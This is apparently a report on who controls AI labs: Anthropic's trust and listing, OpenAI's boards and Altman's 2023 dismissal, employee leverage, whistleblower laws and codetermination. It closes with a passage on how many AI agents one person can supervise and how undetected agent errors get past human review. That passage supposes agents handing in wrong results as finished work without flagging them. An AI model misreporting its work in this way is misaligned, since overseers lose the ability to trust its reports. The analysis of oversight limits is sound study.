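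According to most reports, the trust fills four of the board's seven seats, which leaves three for the shareholders, and so in practice for the founders. But the trust seems to have only partial control over its fourth seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-written summary of news coverage, describes a director whom the trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

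Stock exchange rules would normally require the nominating committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. If the account of the seventh seat is right, the trust and the founders can each fill three seats on their own, and they must both agree on the deciding seventh.

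The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit. It would have to rely on the directors to do so, or replace its own directors with people who would. Its majority on the board has also been fragile. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors resigned the following month, and the seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal.

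### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms, which makes this a case of co-option. They own no shares in Anthropic. In late October one of the five seats was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

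None of the four made a career in AI safety. But in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Someone who ran a central bank through a financial crisis may well be better than a researcher at refusing powerful people. But they have to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous, and many of the best-informed people work for the company.

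The trust's power has no expiry date, but its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could override it. The required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The override was meant to protect investors if the trustees behaved badly.

That power seems to have changed with the listing. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz then read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees would vote with their E shares, which Anthropic gives out almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. If he is right, insiders now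 hold most of a power that was meant to protect investors, and outside investors cannot use it without them.

The founders' F share, and the power it gives them, lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for a 90-day period, though Libnanews reports that the company takes the share back only after another 450 days. The employees' E shares expire with it. The trust would then be much stronger, and ordinary shareholders would elect the remaining directors. KSL reports that the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need years to replace even the shareholder-elected directors.

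### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's directors have to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

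Public benefit corporation status gives directors a legal defence if they turn down money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He says its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other things.

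The law does much less to make directors put the public first. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a balancing decision is acceptable if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A board could probably satisfy this test whether it released a risky model or held it back. Only shareholders can sue the directors over such a decision, and they need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares if that is less. When Anthropic listed, 2% of it was worth about $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. People who own no shares may still be able to sue the company on other grounds.

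There is little experience to go on, because few public benefit corporations are on the stock market. They include the glasses maker Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Even then, people may find it hard to agree on whether Anthropic has passed, because it could argue that staying ahead of less careful rivals is itself good for humanity.

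### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It owned only about 26% of the company when this structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, so here too voting power doesn't match ownership.

Like Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. If that board made a serious mistake, the power to replace it would rest largely with the same people. Anthropic's trustees are at least not directors of the company they oversee.

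The Safety and Security Committee is OpenAI's main attempt at separation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's board but is not a member of it. OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general confirmed the committee's power to stop releases. They also require the company's directors to set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may weigh safety against revenue. But the committee's members still answer to the rest of the Foundation's board.

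### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had already tried to use its power over the chief executive in November 2023. At the time, a six-member nonprofit board controlled the business directly and had no duty to earn profits for investors. Its members included Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, who had helped found the company.

On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, and gave almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

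The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She and other executives began pressing for Altman's return, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

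Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would come back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable stakes in the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former technology executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's inquiry concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that his conduct had not required his dismissal.

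Toner later gave some of the reasons in an interview, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever gave a fuller account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, in which he accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people it concerned. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer clearly friendly to Altman.

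Sutskever also testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. In the days after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever had taken part in these events and had an interest in how people saw them, and the accusations in the memo are not findings. But his testimony explains why the board, which seems to have planned the vote with some care, was so poorly prepared for what came after it.

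In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But they lacked real authority because the company was worth little without its staff. The employees' power came more from being able to leave together than from what they knew, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving.

One failure does not prove that such a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive. The directors might have done better if they had published their evidence, secured Microsoft's support and lined up a successor whom the staff respected. They might still have lost, because the turmoil threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

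Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the new structure has made such a reversal easier in one respect, because Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the directors.

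### The dispute over mission guardians

Mission guardians are people who do not answer to investors and may put a company's stated purpose above profit. OpenAI's directors had this role in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees have it now. Lawyers disagree about what is likely to go wrong with mission guardians.

A student note in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), argues that guardians tend to yield to profit. Altman's return is the obvious example, but the pressure can also be less visible. An AI lab needs huge sums for chips, so a guardian who blocks a profitable product also threatens the next round of funding and the mission research that depends on it. Employees paid partly in shares have a financial reason to object too. Guardians may give way on one release after another without deciding to abandon the mission.

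Fried and Reiter (2026) worry more about guardians who do use their power. They argue that these guardians can harm both the investors and the mission. A guardian with no money at stake has less reason to avoid an expensive mistake, and if the guardians choose their own successors, investors cannot vote them out. The mission can also suffer because the people and the technology may go elsewhere. If OpenAI's directors had refused to back down, most of the staff might have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have stopped them.

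The example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's partly supports both sides. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled its finances and appointed its chief executive. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Several American states then sold their pension funds' investments in Unilever. Unilever's shareholders thus bore the financial consequences of a decision they had no part in and many may have opposed.

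The independent board of Ben & Jerry's also got its way only briefly. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep supplying the settlements. The board sued, failed to get a court order blocking the sale, and settled. It had a contract, a famous brand and a sympathetic public, but Unilever owned the assets and could sell them. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in 2025, saying the company had lost its promised independence.

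A company that sells ice cream in the wrong place can stop the next year, but a dangerous AI model might do harm that nobody can undo. If so, it may be worth accepting some serious mistakes by an AI company's guardians to prevent a much worse one by its managers. Series approval is worthwhile for the same reason when bad projects lose far more than good ones gain.

The guardians' powers also matter. Replacing a chief executive is so disruptive that they will rarely try it, and may cause a crisis when they do, which fits both sides' worries. Delaying one release by a month is much easier to defend to staff and investors. OpenAI's safety committee has this kind of power. Anthropic's trustees have no such direct power under the prospectus, though loops found that the company must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the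 trust time to act through its directors.

### The case for leaving founders in charge

Another way to resist investors is to let the founders keep control. They know the technology and the staff, and shareholders who want faster growth cannot replace them. A founder who wants to delay a product for safety has more freedom to do so than a hired executive who might lose the next board vote. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There are seven of them, and having to persuade each other provides some protection against one founder's bad judgment.

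Investors do not seem to have suffered from such arrangements on average. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies initial public offerings. Among technology companies that listed from 1980 on, those with more than one class of shares at listing beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Multiple share classes have also become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025, 15 had them.

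These figures are weak evidence that founder control causes high returns. Investors are more likely to accept poor voting rights from a company they expect to do well, so the best companies may be the ones that can insist on them. A single company can also produce a high average. If nine companies matched the market and a tenth beat it by 190 points, the ten would beat it by an average of 19 points. And three years is short compared with how long a founder may stay. The finance scholars Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with multi-class shares start out with higher valuations than similar companies, but that this advantage tends to disappear after several years.

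Share returns also don't measure effects on anyone who is not a shareholder. A founder who releases a dangerous product early may make investors richer while other people bear the risk. Founder control protects the mission only as long as the founders believe in it and judge it well, and few people can overrule them if they change their minds. At Anthropic, the trust might be able to do so if it kept its majority on the board, but nobody at SpaceX has comparable power over Musk.

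In the table, people are "represented" if they can choose, instruct or remove the person who holds the post, or if the law requires that person to serve their interests. Members of the public are listed in the last column because of directors' legal duties, but they do not select or remove anyone.

| Post | Who selects | Who can remove | Who is represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's chief executive | The board | Holders of ten-vote shares, mostly Musk | Shareholders, above all Musk |
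| Directors of Meta and Alphabet | Shareholders, with founders holding most votes | The same shareholders | Shareholders, above all the founders |
| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not re-electing them | No group of voters; their task is to protect the company's purpose |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | The trust, apparently with the nominating committee's consent for one seat | The trust, with the same exception | Shareholders and people the company affects |
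| Anthropic's other directors | Shareholders, with the founders decisive | The same shareholders | The same groups, but only shareholders vote |
| Anthropic's chief executive | The board | The board | The same groups, through the board |
| Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | The existing directors | The other directors | No group of voters; the law binds them to the nonprofit's mission |
| Directors of OpenAI's company | The Foundation | The Foundation | Shareholders and people the company affects; on safety, the mission alone |
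| OpenAI's chief executive | The company's board | The company's board, though staff and Microsoft helped reverse this in 2023 | The same groups, through the board |

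## Can employees check or change what their company does?

Employees have no formal say in who runs OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, beyond any votes that come with their shares. Yet OpenAI's staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave.

### Where employees' power comes from

That threat worked because the staff would have been very hard to replace. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Her informants support a union there, so they have a reason to stress their own importance, but the high pay labs offer researchers suggests they are right. The informants want to organise soon, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

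One resignation seldom stops a project. Employees usually have to act together, and each may wait to see who else will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this problem in 1978. Suppose 100 engineers are considering a letter against a contract. Ten will sign whatever happens, 30 more will sign once it has ten names, and the other 60 will sign once it has 50. The letter stops at 40 signatures. If ten of those 60 had been willing to sign after 40 names, all 100 would have signed. The number of signatures can therefore be a poor guide to how many people agree.

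It is easier to be among the first to sign a petition when the names are kept secret. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will not learn who has signed.

Employees also know things that regulators, journalists and even directors do not, so outsiders usually need an employee's help to find out whether a lab's account is complete. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, its main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

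The law also gives employees some power. Depending on the country, they may have a right to form a union, report a danger to a regulator or elect some of the directors. These rights matter most to staff who would be easy to replace.

### What weakens it

Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, often on condition that they stay, so resigning can cost them a lot of money. Steinhorn gives stock options as one reason unions are rare in the industry. In America, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other jobs.

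In its exit documents, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could still criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI withdrew the terms that year, after journalists reported them.

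Some contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain forbid employees from criticizing the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over military work revealed the clause in October 2026. Google then told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifetime part from contracts for new hires. It did not change existing contracts, though Steinhorn reports that it is considering doing so.

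British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a legally protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health. But to rely on this, an employee has to know about it and be confident that a court would find her disclosure protected. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate people.

Foreign staff have more to lose. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country. A famous researcher could probably find a new sponsor easily, but the deadline makes an open quarrel with the company much riskier for a junior engineer.

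Employers can also dismiss people who protest. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud services and AI to Israel's government and military. Most American employers can dismiss someone for no reason, or for any reason the law does not forbid.

### Google's staff and military contracts

The best-known success for employees in AI came in 2018, over Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

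The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors despite the employees' victory, and Google withdrew its promise in February 2025. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that the company has since agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against that deal, without success. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an earlier letter urging both companies to resist Pentagon pressure for looser limits on military AI. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway.

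The staff won in 2018 but lost in 2026, after it had become harder for both companies and engineers to refuse military work. The 2018 contract was small, and a Google executive told staff it was worth $9 million. By 2026 military work was a larger business, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar deals, so an engineer who wanted to avoid it had fewer places to go. Anthropic had refused such terms, and the Pentagon responded by ordering its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, which showed other companies what could happen if they refused.

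About 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union in April 2025, according to Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). A year later, 98% of the union's members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union as the representative of the whole group. Only existing members voted, and Fortune quotes Google's reply that DeepMind's staff in general had not.

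The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old promise. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individual employees to refuse projects they find immoral. One organiser told The National that the company had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff might consider a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

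In May 2026 Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The talks failed, and on November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer who said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", and a Google spokesman who said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. As of early December the ballot had not taken place. It would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, and the unions need more votes for than against.

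Even if the unions win recognition, Google may not have to discuss military contracts with them. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that compulsory bargaining would cover pay, hours and holidays, but not business strategy. The unions' petition mentions only those three subjects. The unions might have more luck bargaining for a right to refuse particular projects, which looks more like an ordinary working condition than a ban on military customers does. But Google would have to choose to discuss it, and might do so if it feared that researchers would otherwise leave.

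### A letter that executives also signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter published on July 28, 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies soon after publication, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026).

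The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A junior employee took little risk in adding her name below theirs. In Granovetter's model, famous early signatories help because cautious people no longer have to wait for many others to sign first.

The letter's modest wording also helped, because it did not ask any company to stop or slow down immediately. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later, whatever they thought of doing it now. Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because they preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis.

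Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Amodei called for slower development in September, but it is hard to credit the letter with this, since he had signed it himself. The letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies worry about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence that employees can make their leaders do something the leaders oppose.

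### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Less than three months later, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI's security staff summoned the researchers in September and asked to search their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

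OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz adds that, according to OpenAI, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the investigation began after a September article described the design of Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. The company suspected the three of passing details of its models' designs to the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Such designs are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Anthropic lets its staff share a great deal with METR, but it also makes an exception for model designs.

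The researchers deny leaking secrets and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email, according to Báo Mới's *Bí mật đằng sau việc OpenAI sa thải ba nhà nghiên cứu*. All three had warned colleagues that new designs could make it harder to follow what a model is thinking, and Korbak believes his warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

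Both accounts could be partly true, since the three might have broken a rule and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because they were critics. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. An independent reviewer would need to know what the three shared, what OpenAI's policies allowed, and how the company had treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish the details if they would reveal its designs, but it could show them to such a reviewer in confidence.

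Whichever account is right, the dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to METR. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid them all. OpenAI says it still supports outside oversight, and in November it gave METR and three other organisations some access to its internal systems.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report wrongdoing or danger, but only if they report the right kind of thing to the right people.

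| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law itself | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate |
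| The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of companies listed on a stock exchange, and some contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, members of Congress or their managers |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | An internal channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public |

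California's law comes closest to a rule made for AI labs, but it covers a small part of their staff. It would not protect a salesperson who found a dangerous test result. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give the employees covered by the law an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on any investigation. An older Californian law protects employees in general who report illegal acts, but a dangerous AI model may be legal.

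If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The three OpenAI researchers probably had jobs that this protection covers. Their warnings to managers might be protected if they reasonably believed that the new designs created a catastrophic risk. Their conversations with METR or Greenblatt probably would not be, because neither is a public authority.

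Federal whistleblower law was mostly written for problems other than AI risk. When Anthropic listed, its staff gained protection under Sarbanes–Oxley for reporting that the company has misled investors about a risk. Reporting only the risk itself may not be protected. Another federal statute rewards people whose information helps the securities regulator impose large fines. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report AI dangers. As introduced, it covered contractors as well as employees, and included dangers that involved no breach of existing law.

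The European rules cover the most people. They allow someone to go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but if her American employer then dismissed her, the European rules would probably do little to help her.

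### Seats on the board

Employees can warn people by whistleblowing, but this gives them no vote in the company's decisions. The strongest form of employee representation in the law of any large economy is codetermination, a legal right of employees to elect some of the directors or take part in certain decisions. Germany has the best-known version.

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the management board's members. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Only employees in Germany count toward these thresholds, so an American lab with a small office in Munich doesn't have to give its employees there any seats.

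Even with half the seats, employees have less than half the power, because the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. On a board of 20, if all ten shareholder directors want a new chief executive and all ten employee directors object, the shareholders win by 11 votes to 10. But if one shareholder director sides with the employees, the employees win by 11 to 9. Employees therefore have influence when the shareholder directors disagree.

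German employees can also elect works councils, which deal with workplace conditions. For example, a works council has to agree before the employer introduces technology that monitors staff. It has no comparable veto over what the company sells.

Economists have long worried that investors would put less money into a company if workers could use board seats to demand a larger share of the returns. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested this using a German reform of August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the reform were otherwise much alike, so differences between them are fairly good evidence of the board seats' effects. As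 a check, the paper looked for the same differences among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

The study found that having employee directors had no effect on wages or on the share of company income that went to workers. Investment did not fall. Companies with employee directors had more capital, roughly 40–50% more according to imprecise estimates in an early version of the study.

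Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a weaker right in *Voice at Work*. From 1991, employees of Finnish companies with at least 150 staff had the right to representatives on a board or an advisory body if they asked for them. The representatives held roughly a fifth of the places and could not vote on choosing managers. The economists compared how companies above and below the threshold changed after the law came in. Productivity and the chance of survival rose slightly in companies covered by the law. The law had no measurable effect on how many people quit, and at most small benefits for wages, health and job security. Interviews suggested that it mainly helped managers and workers share information.

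These small effects could mean that codetermination is harmless. If investors keep investing and wages stay the same, an AI company could give its staff some board seats without much fear for its funding. But the effects may also be small because the employees had too little power to change much. Representatives with a third of the votes lose whenever the rest of the board votes together, and Finnish representatives cannot vote on the most important appointments.

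The effects look larger in companies where employees hold half the board seats, which gives some support to the second reading. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that German companies where employees held half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they held a third. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider later found that skilled workers at companies with half the seats held by employees were better protected from layoffs when their industry did badly, but earned 3.3% less. Neither result is as reliable as the one from 1994, since only companies with more than 2,000 employees have to give them half the seats, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

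Employee directors may be worth having at an AI company for the information they pass on, even if they lose every vote. Before the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs that did not reach the responsible leaders. A director whom engineers trusted might have heard about them, though nobody has tested this. But a minority of employee directors could not stop a release without a veto over certain decisions or allies among the other directors. None of these studies measured whether companies with employee directors were safer for the public.

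### Do employees speak for the public?

The staff revolt over Altman's dismissal is a reason to doubt that employee directors would be cautious. If employee directors had held half of OpenAI's board seats in 2023, they would very likely have voted to keep him. In Germany, too, employee directors seem to have used their power mainly to protect jobs.

Employees' shares add to the conflict. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of her company's shares, and a three-month delay to its next model would cut the share price by 3%, costing her $120,000. If the model is dangerous, most of the harm will fall on people who own no shares. She may still argue for the delay, but if her colleagues all tell the board that the model is ready, the board should take into account that they stand to gain financially from releasing it on time.

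The same conflict makes some warnings more believable, such as those of Kokotajlo, who gave up his equity. *Pacing the Frontier* cost its signatories much less. They asked for tools to slow every company together, which would harm their employers less than slowing alone and might make it harder for new rivals to catch up. The DeepMind staff are making a more expensive demand, because they are asking their employer to give up revenue, but few of them would notice the loss of one contract in their pay.

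An employee can be sincere and still disagree with most of the public. AI researchers are unusually well paid, and many live in a few cities. Some citizens would want Google to supply their country's armed forces, but they have no vote in a DeepMind union ballot. AI workers also differ in their priorities. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that their American counterparts cared more about the survival of humanity than about military contracts.

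Employees are among the few people who can see a danger before a product leaves the company, which is a good reason to protect their warnings but a weaker reason to let them decide what risks everyone else should take. Outsiders can't choose or remove employees, and no law requires an engineer to serve the public's interests the way a director may have to.

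## What changes when AI agents do the technical work?

Employees can hold up a project only if the company needs them to carry it out. During 2026, AI agents did a growing share of the technical work at the leading labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's researchers worked more hours than their agents until June. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. In October, agents did 5.7 days of work per researcher each day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times, and over a tenth had at least 16.

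A researcher with 16 agents has some of a manager's problems. She chooses what they work on and has to judge results she did not produce.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Garicano's formula for the span of control, 1/(h(1 − F)), also applies to AI agents. F is the share of tasks they solve without help, and h is the time, in days, that a person needs for each task they can't solve. Suppose each agent takes on one task a day and solves 99% of its tasks, and a person needs half a day for each of the rest. One person can then oversee 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 agents, which together take on 200 tasks a day. Faster agents would not raise that total. If each agent took on ten tasks a day, one person could oversee only 20 agents.

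On long tasks, agents succeed far less than 99% of the time. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. If each failure took up half a day of a person's time, one person could oversee about four such agents. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). At the same half day per failure, one person could oversee nearly ten monitoring agents but fewer than three coding agents.

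A company might also struggle to tell whether its agents had reached 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more test tasks, which would have to be very short. Even 80% is hard to reach in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' own figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

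How long each exception takes matters as much as how often exceptions come up. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If that took half a day each time, one person could oversee two agents. If it took ten minutes of an eight-hour day, one person could oversee about 55. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the share of changes that staff fully delegated rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and that a person still checked every change before release. Even if the agents never needed help, a person who spent ten minutes on each check could check at most 48 changes a day.

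### Mistakes that look like finished work

The formula also assumes that agents flag every task they fail. Suppose the 200 agents in the first example get 5% of tasks wrong. They flag 1% as exceptions and hand in the other 4% as finished. Their supervisor still gets two questions a day and has no reason to think anything has changed, but eight wrong results a day now go into use.

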